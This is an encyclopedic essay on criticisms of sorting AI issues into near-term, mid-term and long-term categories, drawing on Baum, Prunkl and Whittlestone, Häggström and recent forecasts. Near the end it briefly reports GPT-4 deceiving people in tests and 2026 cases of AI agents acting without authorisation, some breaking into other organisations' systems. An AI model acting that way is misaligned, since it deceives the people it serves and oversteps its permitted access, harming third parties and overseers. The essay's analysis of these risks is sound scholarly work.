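# Criticisms of dividing AI into near-term, mid-term and long-term categories

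## What the three labels mean and where they came from

Researchers, campaigners and governments often sort artificial intelligence (AI), and the problems it raises, by how far off they think it is. Near-term AI is AI that exists now or that people expect soon. Long-term AI is either AI much more capable than today's or AI whose effects lie far in the future, depending on the author. Mid-term AI is whatever falls between. Some authors write "short-term" for near-term and "medium-term" for mid-term. Authors also draw the boundaries between the categories in different places.

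Hiring software that ranks women below equally qualified men is a near-term issue, because employers already use software to screen applicants. Edward Parson and colleagues, among others, want a mid-term category, which would include AI that takes over functions that markets or states now perform, such as setting prices or allocating public money. The usual long-term issue is loss of control over AI more capable than people. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, listed it among the topics for a century-long programme at Stanford University. He described it as a speculation that superintelligences (machines smarter than humans across a wide range of tasks) might not act as humans wish and might threaten humanity.

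A few other terms recur in the debate. Human-level AI is AI with at least a person's general intelligence; many authors call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In 2016 the US government defined it as a "notional future AI system" that behaves at least as intelligently as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks" (reprinted in Robotics Law Journal, 2016). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

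People tend to associate the AI ethics research community with harms from present systems, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and the AI safety research community with dangers from more capable ones. The communities overlap, and so do their subjects. For example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) aims to prevent accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Hiring software that discriminates by mistake would meet that definition.

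### Early uses

The labels predate the dispute that made them popular. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. It asked the panellists to consider, when reflecting on "the long term", the prospect that computers would reach "human-level" abilities or surpass human intelligence. So "long-term" already suggested very capable AI as well as a distant date.

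Horvitz, who commissioned the panel as the society's president, wrote in 2014 that one team had studied the near term, another "more speculative long-term outcomes", and another legal and ethical challenges. Hindsight may have influenced those descriptions. In the programme of IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009), where Horvitz co-moderated a session on the panel, one of the subgroups is called "concerns, control and guidelines", with no mention of a time frame.

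The labels spread from about 2015. In January, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) divided a research agenda into short-term and long-term priorities in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. The short-term priorities included the effects of automation on jobs, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the engineering of reliable systems. For the long term, they considered systems that would learn "with human-like breadth" and outdo people at most cognitive tasks. They gave no date for such systems, and argued only that the chance of building them in the foreseeable future was not negligible and justified a modest investment, just as a small chance of a house fire justifies insurance.

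Verification, which means proving that a system has certain desired properties, appears under both of their headings. Russell and his co-authors thought that methods for ordinary software would also help with far more capable systems. They saw verifying systems that modify themselves, possibly many times in succession, as a distinctively long-term problem. In a later version under the same title, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) counted over 8,000 signatures on the open letter that rested on this agenda, so many people in the field had at least seen it divided this way.

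Later in 2015 Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, published the essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. It is an early use of both labels but not the earliest, since Steinhardt cites the agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. He asked whether AI should be engineered as carefully as a bridge, and whether it also needs extra precautions.

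He answered yes to the question about ordinary care, even in the short term. He said machine-learning models were opaque and fragile, and cited a program for recognising names in text whose accuracy fell from 92% to 58% on a superficially similar dataset. His yes to the question about extra precautions was more tentative and concerned the long term, for which he listed cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons, AI that pursues too narrow a goal, mass unemployment, and systems too opaque for people to understand or correct.

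Within a single year, researchers who broadly agreed with one another put similar issues under different labels. Russell and his co-authors treated autonomous weapons and unemployment as short-term topics in the agenda that Steinhardt cites, while Steinhardt discussed both under the long-term impacts of advanced AI. (He had worse versions in mind, such as a sudden worldwide spike in unemployment.) He also included there the possibility that humans lose sovereignty to autonomous systems with executive functions in government or the economy, which is close to the example now used for the mid-term. He used the phrase "medium term" once, in passing, for the period in which he expected some risks to materialise.

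### The quarrel over superintelligence

A public argument turned these headings into the names of two sides. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates repeated its warning that machines smarter than people might be dangerous. Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, replied in *The New York Times* in 2016 that this was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", among which she named sexism and racism in machine-learning systems. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, also an AI researcher, suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not merit attention, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that it could merit attention. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*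 (Baum 2018) cites these exchanges as evidence of a widening divide.

The same argument came up at four symposia on AI that the White House held in 2016. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, a podcast conversation with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum, recalled watching all four and hearing researchers often insist that talks should cover only short-term issues. The Future of Life Institute, which produced the podcast, similarly reported that many speakers at the first two wanted attention on "short-term concerns over long-term concerns of artificial general intelligence".

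The government published its own conclusions on 12 October 2016 in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In the opening letter, two White House officials called it "very unlikely" that machines would match human intelligence broadly within 20 years. The report therefore concluded that "long-term concerns about super-intelligent General AI" should have little effect on policy at the time, in a sentence quoted in Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016).

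The council still recommended research on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, calls the result "very promising". When officials classed an issue as long-term, they left it to researchers rather than regulators.

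Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, quote the report slightly differently, as "long-term concerns of AGI", and say that the phrase implicitly equates the long term with AGI. Their wording is closer to the Future of Life Institute's sentence about the speakers than to the sentence in Engadget's article, so the exact phrase deserves some caution. Their reading holds with either wording, because the long-term concern in both is about human-level AI or something beyond it.

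Six days before the report appeared, Baum (2016) had described the dispute to general readers in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote that one group of experts wants action now against superintelligent machines, even if they are decades or centuries away, because the catastrophe could be so large, while the other group finds this fear speculative and premature. The second group prefers to work on problems with existing and near-future AI, such as automated race and gender bias, violence by military robots and injuries from self-driving cars.

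Baum used the labels freely in that article but also doubted them. He wrote that if short-term and long-term AI were fundamentally distinct, it might be worth debating which deserves more attention, but that they are "not so distinct". He compared a military drone that kills civilians along with its targets to a share-trading superintelligence that ends up attacking people. Both machines cause a harmful side effect while pursuing another goal, and avoiding such side effects was an unsolved technical problem in both cases.

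### Presentists and futurists

In his 2018 paper, Baum named the two groups presentists and futurists. Presentists hold that "Attention should go to existing and near-term AI," while futurists hold that "Attention should go to the potential for radically transformative long-term AI." Neither claim includes a forecast, so a presentist could expect human-level AI within a lifetime and still think working on it today is a poor use of effort, and a futurist could think it is centuries away.

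Baum traced the futurists back to the first decades of AI research, when I. J. Good warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. Presentism, according to Baum, began after early predictions of human-level AI had failed. Most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks, and "mainstream" AI came to mean this work.

He found two different motives among futurists. Some want to build machines with general intelligence, which they regard as the field's original ambition. Others hold the ethical view that future lives count as much as present ones. Since there may be a great many future lives, they look for anything that could change humanity's course for good or ill, and they are interested in AI only because they believe it could. When deciding what deserves attention, they weigh advanced AI against nuclear war and global warming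 more than against biased software.

According to Baum, presentists have mostly professional reasons for focusing on current AI. They want to work on real systems, they consider claims about distant AI untestable, and some worry about the field's reputation after earlier cycles of hype and disappointment. Those who study social questions choose ones that existing systems raise.

The camps are therefore very mixed. Ng, who thought the future too uncertain to plan for, and Crawford, who wanted action against discrimination, are both presentists. Someone trying to build human-level AI and someone trying to stop it from killing everyone can both be futurists. Presentist also does not mean the same as AI ethics, since Baum counted most AI research as presentist, including work by people who take no interest in its social effects. He called the division a generalisation and acknowledged that some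 experts accept both claims. He based his description on reading and on dealings with the two groups, not on a survey, so his paper is good evidence that both positions exist but weak evidence of how many people hold each.

### Systems, issues and groups of people

Authors apply the same labels to AI systems, issues, and groups of researchers. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that the labels are used for issues and communities, and Baum also uses them for AI itself in his two claims. In the hiring example, the program is a near-term system because employers can run it now. Discrimination against this year's applicants is a near-term issue. A researcher who thinks such discrimination should take priority over any worry about superintelligence belongs to the near-term camp.

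The labels don't always match as they do in that example, though they are easy to confuse when they do. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality, which would give a near-term system a long-term effect. They describe most of their own research as being about the medium-to-long-term impacts of near-to-medium-term capabilities, which makes them hard to place in either camp. Steinhardt worried about highly capable AI and proposed a programme of research on it under the heading "Long-term Goals, Near-term Research". Someone who reads the phrase "long-term AI research" has to work out whether it refers to advanced systems, distant consequences, or the circle the author belongs to.

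Labels can also separate research communities that share a problem. The National Science and Technology Council separated long-term concerns from current policy, but noted that fairness and safety are related challenges at a technical level. In both, engineers try to avoid unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that failures are unlikely.

### What critics and defenders disagree about

The labels are still in use. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that cites sources from August 2025, Müller and Spielkamp say the group takes "current, short-term, mid-term, as well as long-term risks" seriously, though they think AGI gets far too much of the attention. They list "current" and "short-term" separately, whereas many other authors count present problems as near-term. They also write of near-term and long-term "perspectives"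 that are at odds, so they use the labels for schools of thought as well as for risks.

Critics and defenders of the labels disagree on three questions. The first is whether an issue can fit into a single category. Critics point to cases like biased software with lasting effects, and defenders reply that defining precisely what each label measures would settle many such cases. The second is whether the labels divide researchers and leave some subjects unstudied, or merely describe a disagreement over priorities that would exist under any name. The third is whether alternatives, such as separate scales for how capable a system is and how far off its effects are, would be better or would have the same problems in a form that fewer people could use.

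## The objection that the labels combine several different distinctions

Russell's group and Steinhardt could put autonomous weapons under opposite labels because it was unclear whether "term" referred to the date of a problem, the power of the machines involved or the size of the damage. In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone made this ambiguity a general objection to the labels.

Prunkl and Whittlestone do not object to dividing up the field. Philosophers, lawyers, economists and computer scientists all study AI's effects on society, and they need some way to find collaborators and spot neglected questions. Because AI's effects cut across sectors and academic disciplines, the obvious ways to sort the work, Prunkl and Whittlestone think it may also help to sort by people's priorities and assumptions.

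Critics argue that writers use "near-term" and "long-term" to answer several questions at once: when an issue arises, what kind of AI it involves, how well people understand it, how high the stakes are, and how long the consequences last. Each label therefore stands for a cluster of answers. A typical near-term issue arises about now, from existing or foreseeable systems, and has mostly immediate consequences, which may be large or small. A typical long-term issue arises far in the future, from large advances in AI, and could cause severe and very long-lasting harm.

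Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that sorting people into two clusters can hide quite different beliefs within each one. It also leads people in different clusters to misread each other, as Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni misread Bostrom when the two argued about superintelligence.

### Where the definitions change tests

Their main evidence is a table of definitions from five publications dated 2017 to 2019. Four of these cover both labels, but the fifth, a blog post by Viktoriya Krakovna, describes only the near term.

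Miles Brundage's definition, which the table lists under "near-term", uses the term "short-term" in the original, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours. He says short-term policy covers issues that society is "grappling with today", such as algorithmic bias and liability for driverless cars. Long-term policy covers issues that arise only, or to a much greater extent, "when AI is much more advanced than it is today". He therefore defines short-term issues by date and long-term issues by how capable AI is. In his next sentence, which Prunkl and Whittlestone do not quote, he also brings in duration, saying that long-term issues will have "very long-lasting consequences".

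In a 2019 article on bridging near-term and long-term concerns, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh put more weight on how clearly people can see a problem. Parson and colleagues, in a 2019 introduction to AI in its strategic context, define the long-term category by how bad the consequences could be.

| Author | What makes an issue near-term | What makes an issue long-term |
|---|---|---|
| Baum | Capability: it concerns "existing and near-term AI" | Capability: it concerns "radically transformative" AI |
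| Brundage | Date: society already faces it | Capability: it needs far more advanced AI, or grows much worse with it |
| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Date and certainty: it is immediate, with "fairly clear players and parameters" | Date and certainty: it is further off and "less certain" |
| Parson and colleagues | Date: it comes from AI applications that exist or will exist very soon | Extremity: it belongs to "the existential risks of extreme AI advances" |

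Baum applies one test to both labels, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh apply the same pair of tests to both. Brundage and Parson's group use a different test for each label. Brundage's short-term test is about how early an issue arises and his long-term test is about how advanced the AI is, so an issue can pass both tests or neither. Automated surveillance is on his short-term list, and it might well become much worse with more advanced AI, which would make it long-term too. A problem that first appears in three years, with slightly better systems, passes neither test.

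Some placements in Prunkl and Whittlestone's table were judgement calls. They put Parson and colleagues' near-term definition in the row for impacts, but in their text they cite the same work as an example of defining near-term issues by the systems that cause them. Either reading is fair, since the definition mentions both existing applications and existing social concerns.

The critics examined five publications, which they chose themselves. These show that careful writers on this subject used the labels inconsistently, but not how common the inconsistency was.

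### The four dimensions

In place of two labels, Prunkl and Whittlestone propose four dimensions. Each is a scale with many positions between its ends.

- Capabilities: whether to focus on current AI systems or on much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to focus on immediate effects on society or to consider effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to focus on issues that are fairly certain and well understood or on more speculative ones.
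- Extremity: whether to focus on effects at every scale or to give priority to those that may be particularly large.

Capabilities and impacts both relate to time, so "long-term" could reasonably refer to AI that doesn't exist yet or to effects our grandchildren will feel. Prunkl and Whittlestone therefore treat capabilities and impacts as competing interpretations of the time labels.

Certainty and extremity are not directly about time, since a harm can be speculative or well understood whether it is a month or a century away. Prunkl and Whittlestone think these dimensions are better understood as motives for choosing a topic. Ng appeals to certainty in his remark about overpopulation on Mars, because he doubts that anyone can work productively on a problem so far from experience. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, appealed to extremity when it expressed more interest in developments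 that "would affect more people and more deeply". The best-understood problems are seldom the most extreme, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the tension between these motives may be a main cause of the divide between the two communities.

Separating readings from motives is useful because they call for different remedies. If two people mean different things by "long-term", a definition clears up the confusion. If one wants to work on the more certain problems and the other on the more extreme ones, they can agree on every definition and still disagree about priorities. However, the separation is partly a recommendation, because some authors use these properties to define the labels. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh include certainty in their definition, and Parson's group includes extremity in theirs.

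Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme is also unclear about timing. Their first list of what the labels combine separates when an issue arises from how long its consequences last, but "impacts" then has to cover both. If biased hiring begins today and lowers some families' incomes for two generations, whoever classifies it has to decide whether to go by when it began or how long its effects last.

### Four issues, graded

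Suppose "impacts" means how far into the future the effects reach, and each dimension has only two values. Four familiar issues might then receive the following grades, though a reader could dispute some of them.

| Issue | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software rejects qualified women this year | Current | Immediate | Well understood | Limited |
| The same software entrenches inequality for generations | Current | Distant | Speculative | Large |
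| People use existing AI to spread false information before an election | Current | Immediate | Well understood | Large |
| People lose control of AI far more capable than themselves | Advanced | Distant | Speculative | Large |

The case of this year's rejected applicants is near-term on every dimension, and loss of control is long-term on every dimension. The remaining issues are mixed. Entrenched inequality, for example, is long-term except that it is caused by the same software that rejected this year's applicants. Someone who expects superhuman AI within a few years would change "distant" in the bottom row to "immediate", and then no issue in the table would be long-term on every dimension.

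A recent survey gives some support for grading false information as large, even though people have worried about it for years without calling it a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 AI risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can revise their own. If organisations and governments add no new AI-specific precautions, the experts expected the most severe harms to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within the five years.

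So a panel asked only about the next five years still saw considerable potential for extreme harm. The threshold for "catastrophic" was fairly low by the standards of this debate, though. A financial loss above $100 billion or a million deaths was enough, and both fall far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. These results are evidence against the idea that large harms must be far off, but they don't establish how likely an existential catastrophe is.

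The same survey makes the grades for certainty harder to apply. Its experts spread their estimates across the middle and top of the severity scale, which Saeri and colleagues read as uncertainty about how large the harms will be rather than whether they will happen. False information is well understood in the sense that it exists and people have studied it, but how much damage it will do by 2030 is speculative.

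### Counting the combinations

If each of the four dimensions has two possible values, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible profiles. "Near-term" and "long-term" name two of them, which leaves 14 without a name. Adding a mid-term label reduces the named share from one in eight to one in 27, because three values per dimension give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 profiles, and the labels name only the three that have the same value (near, middling or far) on all four dimensions.

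These figures overstate the problem because they count possible combinations rather than actual issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that the dimensions are not independent. Anyone who wants to study especially large effects may have to accept more speculative questions, and the pace of technical progress affects when its effects arrive. Few issues probably fit many of the 16 profiles. It's hard to think of an issue that needs far more advanced AI, lies in the distant future, is well understood and doesn't matter much.

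Two labels can summarize the four grades well only if the grades are strongly correlated. As a toy model, suppose that every issue leans near or far overall, and that each of its four grades independently matches that lean 90% of the time. All four grades then agree for about 66% of issues (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), and the other third have mixed profiles. If the grades match 95% of the time, about 19% of issues are still mixed. Prunkl and Whittlestone do not estimate the real correlations. They show that mixed issues exist, but a defender of the labels can still hope that there are few of them.

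Even a small number of issues could matter if people overlook them because they don't clearly fit any category. Prunkl and Whittlestone give this reason for doing most of their work on the later effects of fairly modest systems.

### Different reasons for the same priority

Prunkl and Whittlestone list different reasons for working on present-day AI. One person may believe that living people have the first claim on our help, another that advanced AI is too distant or too hard to predict, and a third that today's problems are as serious as any we will ever face. These reasons lead to different behaviour. Evidence of very fast progress in AI ought to make the person who thought advanced AI was distant reconsider. The person who puts living people first would have no new reason to care about future generations, but might conclude that living people are in danger.

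*Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues the reasoning that speakers used when they disagreed about AI risk. Five speakers gave existential risk from AI a low priority because other catastrophic threats, such as nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered pathogens, seemed more credible. Two rejected claims about AI doom as invalid speculation, and two more chains of argument relied on the date being distant. Only the argument about the date concerns time, yet a listener could easily label all of these speakers "near-term". The numbers are too small to show which reason is most common among experts.

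Moral beliefs don't predict priorities very reliably either. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that a person who wants to help the worst-off first is likely to work on fairness or social justice, whatever they think about certainty and extremity. This seems too strong, because the same person could instead try to prevent human extinction if they also held some combination of other beliefs. They might believe, for example, that future people count as much as present ones, that an early death is worse for someone than the injustices they could otherwise relieve, or that some futures contain huge numbers of people who suffer more than anyone does today. If so, that strengthens the case for asking people what they believe instead of inferring it from a label.

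### Lasting effects of present systems

Prunkl and Whittlestone also expect people to overlook the long-term effects of existing technology. They raise entrenched inequality, and ask where applications that depend on personal data might lead, since these are already beginning to change what people regard as private. If "long-term" suggests advanced AI, a researcher interested in the distant future may never consider such questions.

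*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk, including by shifting power among states, technology companies and the public. Its title makes sense only if "near-term" describes the systems and not the size of their consequences. The paper accordingly adopts Baum's capability-based definitions, under which near-term AI already exists or is being developed with a clear path to use, and long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. Because these labels refer only to capability, they can describe a mixed case, such as a near-term system that contributes to existential risk, without new terms.

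Brundage, however, thought that most policy decisions about near-term narrow AI were unlikely to have extremely long-lasting implications "in and of themselves". The disagreement with Prunkl and Whittlestone may come partly from the word "long-lasting", since they don't say how long they mean. An injustice that lasts for 80 years is long-lasting by the usual standards of social policy but brief to someone thinking about the next million years. That person could accept everything Prunkl and Whittlestone say about hiring software and still see no reason to change topic. To persuade them, one would need to do more than raise a question about inequality. One would need to describe a mechanism by which today's software still makes a substantial difference centuries from now, or at least show a reasonable chance that there is one.

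*Bridging the Gap* (2021), which uses the four dimensions to argue for cooperation on AI policy, offers a possible mechanism. Present problems affect how vulnerable a society is when more dangerous systems arrive, even though people who care about the distant future may discount those problems because they expect larger trends to outweigh them. On this account, the direct effects of a surveillance system could fade within decades and still matter enormously if they left a country unable to respond well to a more dangerous system. The argument is plausible and gives futurists a reason to study present systems. But the importance it gives those systems depends on advanced AI, and it does not show that they would have million-year effects on their own.

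### Whether people still run the properties together

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), which Prunkl co-wrote, describes similar confusion in public debate. Its clearest example is Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere. When he criticised the attention existential risk received at the AI Safety Summit, he used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably and contrasted them with "immediate" and "tangible" ones. His contrast treats differences in date, severity and certainty as a single distinction.

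However, that is one speaker, and the other writers whom Swoboda and colleagues criticise, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, mostly blur the distinctions between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential". Those words all describe severity, so mixing them up shows that people use risk vocabulary loosely but doesn't show that they confuse severity with time.

Better evidence comes from definitions of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote a 2024 study of the field by Ahmed and colleagues, according to which practitioners generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events". They also quote a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues that defines safety research on machine learning with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks", where "long-tail" means roughly "catastrophic". Both definitions use separate words for distance in time and severity,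 but combine the two and put the combination at the centre of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this marginalises bias, misinformation, privacy and the short-term harms of near-future systems, although all of these are harms that AI causes.

People with the opposite priorities also commonly combine these distinctions. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that claims of existential risk lack empirical support and distract from surveillance and concentrated power. Its table of risks has separate entries for misaligned superintelligence's evidential status ("hypothetical"), date (5 to 10 years away or more) and observed cases (none), as Prunkl and Whittlestone would want. The text then reduces the table to a single contrast between "observable" and "speculative" risks. Even Saeri and colleagues open by describing a range from "familiar present-day harms to unprecedented and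 potentially catastrophic ones", as if familiarity, date and severity formed a single scale. But they go on to report that experts put false information among the most severe risks of the next five years.

### Why a cluster might be good enough

A defender of the labels can accept almost all of this. Many useful words stand for several properties that usually go together. "Winter" suggests cold weather, short days and bare trees, and people still use the word when a January afternoon is warm. If most AI issues that involve advanced systems are also distant, speculative and very serious, then "long-term" conveys a good deal in one word. A minister or journalist who has time for only one distinction may be better off with an approximate one than with four scales.

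Prunkl and Whittlestone come close to this view. They grant that such divisions "can be useful" and think the labels reflect real differences in priorities, but they worry about giving the labels too much prominence. They ask authors to specify whether they mean capabilities or impacts, which authors can do while still saying "near-term". Baum later distinguished six dimensions of his own and also kept the labels.

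Labels that don't refer to time have the same problem, because any short name for a broad group will mislead somebody. For example, Prunkl and Whittlestone call everyone who works on making AI safe and beneficial the "AI ethics and society" community, a name that doesn't fit people doing technical safety work very well.

Brundage acknowledged with unusual openness that the cluster depends on its parts continuing to coincide. He called his distinction "not very solid" but a "useful preliminary distinction", because it reflected a common view in 2017 that human-level AI was unlikely in the very near term and would have transformative and lasting effects if it came. He said the distinction could fail if advanced AI arrived sooner than people expected, or if the worst economic effects took longer to appear than the safety problems. In either case, "long-term" would still partly describe the machines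 but would be wrong about the timing.

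## The objection that the labels are wrong about time

Brundage thought "long-term" would mislead if advanced AI arrived sooner than people expected in 2017. It hasn't arrived, but many people now expect it much sooner. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, argues that this change in expectations alone makes the labels misleading, and proposes abandoning them.

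AI ethics is often called near-term and AI safety long-term. Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, argues that calling something "long-term" when many leading experts think it may happen this decade "invites confusion". He is concerned with the point at which AI can rival humanity for control and people either get safety right or risk destruction. As late as 2020 or 2021, forecasts usually put that point decades away. The most respected forecast, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, covered a very wide range of dates, with a median about thirty years away. By the middle of 2024, many estimates were under ten years.

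He doesn't say why people should drop the labels instead of moving AI safety into the near-term category. One likely reason is that if biased hiring software and loss of control were both called "near-term", no one could tell from the label which of them a researcher works on.

The argument needs only the fairly weak premise that experts think the event *may* come soon. But it matters who these experts are. Häggström remarks that forecasts get shorter closer to San Francisco and Silicon Valley. People there see new systems early and may know something that others don't. They also work among colleagues who expect fast progress, and many have money or careers that depend on it. So the pattern is some evidence for short timelines, but less than a simple count of experts would suggest.

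Häggström's essay became a book chapter in 2026, and its abstract contrasts "present-day AI" with "future AI". Those phrases avoid any claim about how distant the future systems are, but what they refer to still depends on the date, since what was future AI in 2024 may be present-day AI when someone reads the book.

### Present problems that will last

Häggström objects to "long-term". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) object to both labels in *Views on AI aren't binary*, which they revised in September 2024. They call "near-term" inaccurate because most of the issues it covers, such as bias, inequality and discrimination, will be around for the foreseeable future. They call "long-term" probably inaccurate too, because the control problem (the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want) could cause significant harm within a decade, "if not already". They also dislike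 what each label implies about the people it is applied to.

The point about bias is easy to accept. Crawford wrote about sexism and racism in machine-learning systems in 2016, and researchers and campaigners are still working on them ten years later. Anyone who took "near-term" to mean that the problem would soon be over would have been wrong.

However, Bristow and colleagues judge "near-term" by how long the problem lasts and "long-term" by when it begins. A defender of the labels could insist on using the same test for both. If "term" refers to when a problem begins, "near-term" is right for bias, which has already begun, and only "long-term" is in doubt. If it refers to how long the effects last, "long-term" is right for human extinction, which is permanent, and only "near-term" is in doubt. Either way, one label remains questionable, which is a smaller fault than Bristow and colleagues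 allege.

### A reference point that moves

"Near" means near to some date, usually the date when the author was writing. The EA Forum's *Near-term AI ethics*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines long-term issues much as Brundage did, as those involving AI that is "much more advanced than it is today". The entry was last edited on 22 July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

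Someone who reads the entry in late 2026 has to decide which day "today" refers to. If it means the day of the edit, a problem that only the much more capable systems of 2026 can cause counts as long-term, even if it happened last month. If it means the day of reading, the same problem is no longer long-term, although the entry's wording hasn't changed.

Definitions that use dates have a simpler form of this difficulty. Suppose an author in December 2019 counted anything within five years as near-term and anything more than fifteen years away as long-term. A problem the author expected in 2028 was mid-term at the time. By December 2026 it is at most two years away and therefore near-term, even if the author's forecast never changed.

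An old survey shows the same thing with real forecasts. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom polled experts for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). The typical respondent gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by some time around 2040 to 2050. In 2013 that range was at least 27 years away, which is long-term by most standards. Someone who still holds the same view at the end of 2026 expects it in roughly 14 to 24 years, so with a fifteen-year cut-off the early part of the range is now mid-term.

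The expected date can also recede as time passes. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. According to The Decoder, an online magazine, its users moved their expected date for a "weakly general" AI from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. In December 2024 the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026, and it has since moved to 2027 or 2028. For about two years, forecasts have put the event one or two years away. Anyone who called it near-term during that time agreed with the forecast but could still have been wrong about when it would happen.

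If authors stated their reference date, readers could work out what a label meant when it was written, but they would still have to check whether it was out of date.

### Three issues once called long-term

The first case is superintelligence. In 2016, White House officials thought human-level AI was very unlikely within 20 years. Nothing so far has proved them wrong, but it is no longer safe to assume that forecasters agree with them. Several of the forecasts below have medians before 2036.

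A second case is AI that modifies itself, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark treated as a long-term problem. Researchers at AI companies now routinely use AI to write the software they use to build its successors, and forecasters disagree about how much this speeds them up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, collected some of the estimates in August 2026. Anthropic surveyed its own employees in April, and they reported an average speed-up in coding of about fourfold. A study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figure was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The Anthropic employees may well have overestimated their speed-up. Russell and his co-authors were worried about a machine that rewrites itself many times over without supervision, which neither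 figure measures, but a milder form of the problem already exists.

The third case is loss of control. The 2019 article *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives the risk of AI "developing broad superhuman capabilities" as its example of a longer-term concern. By 2024 Häggström could cite tests in which the language model GPT-4 showed some skill at deceiving people, though he called the instances isolated and relatively harmless. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their AI agents had done things they were not authorised to do, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computer systems. People regained control each time, and permanent loss of control over superhuman AI remains hypothetical.

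These issues moved from one category to the other in stages. For self-improvement and control, a limited version arrived while the extreme version stayed in the future. Writers who called them long-term between 2016 and 2020 may turn out to be right about the extreme version, but they gave readers little reason to expect the limited version within ten years.

### Where current forecasts put advanced AI

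Whether Häggström's objection succeeds depends partly on when advanced AI will arrive, and forecasters disagree about that. They also forecast different events, so each event must be defined before their dates can be compared. The three categories have no standard cut-offs. To test the objection, this section assumes that near-term means within 5 years of December 2026 (until December 2031), mid-term means 5 to 15 years (until December 2041), and long-term means later than that.

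The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is what the group means by AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo put the median date for an Automated Coder in mid-2028 and Eli Lifland put it in mid-2030. Both also moved their January forecasts for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier, Kokotajlo from December 2030 to roughly mid-2029 and Lifland from January 2035 to roughly mid-2033.

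In August the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter, and it added a simple way to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. The method takes the factor *u* by which AI speeds up software engineers and assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that *u* is now 2, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to *u* = 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028. If *u* is only 1.04 today, which Kokotajlo regards as something like a lower bound, about 8.9 doublings are needed and the date becomes the spring of 2030. Both dates are near-term. The calculation depends on the assumption of steady doubling, and Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the group's full model overconfident and lowered its probability of an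 Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

The group's August forecasts all assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, an Automated Coder could arrive in the mid-term even though the near-term forecast was correct given that assumption.

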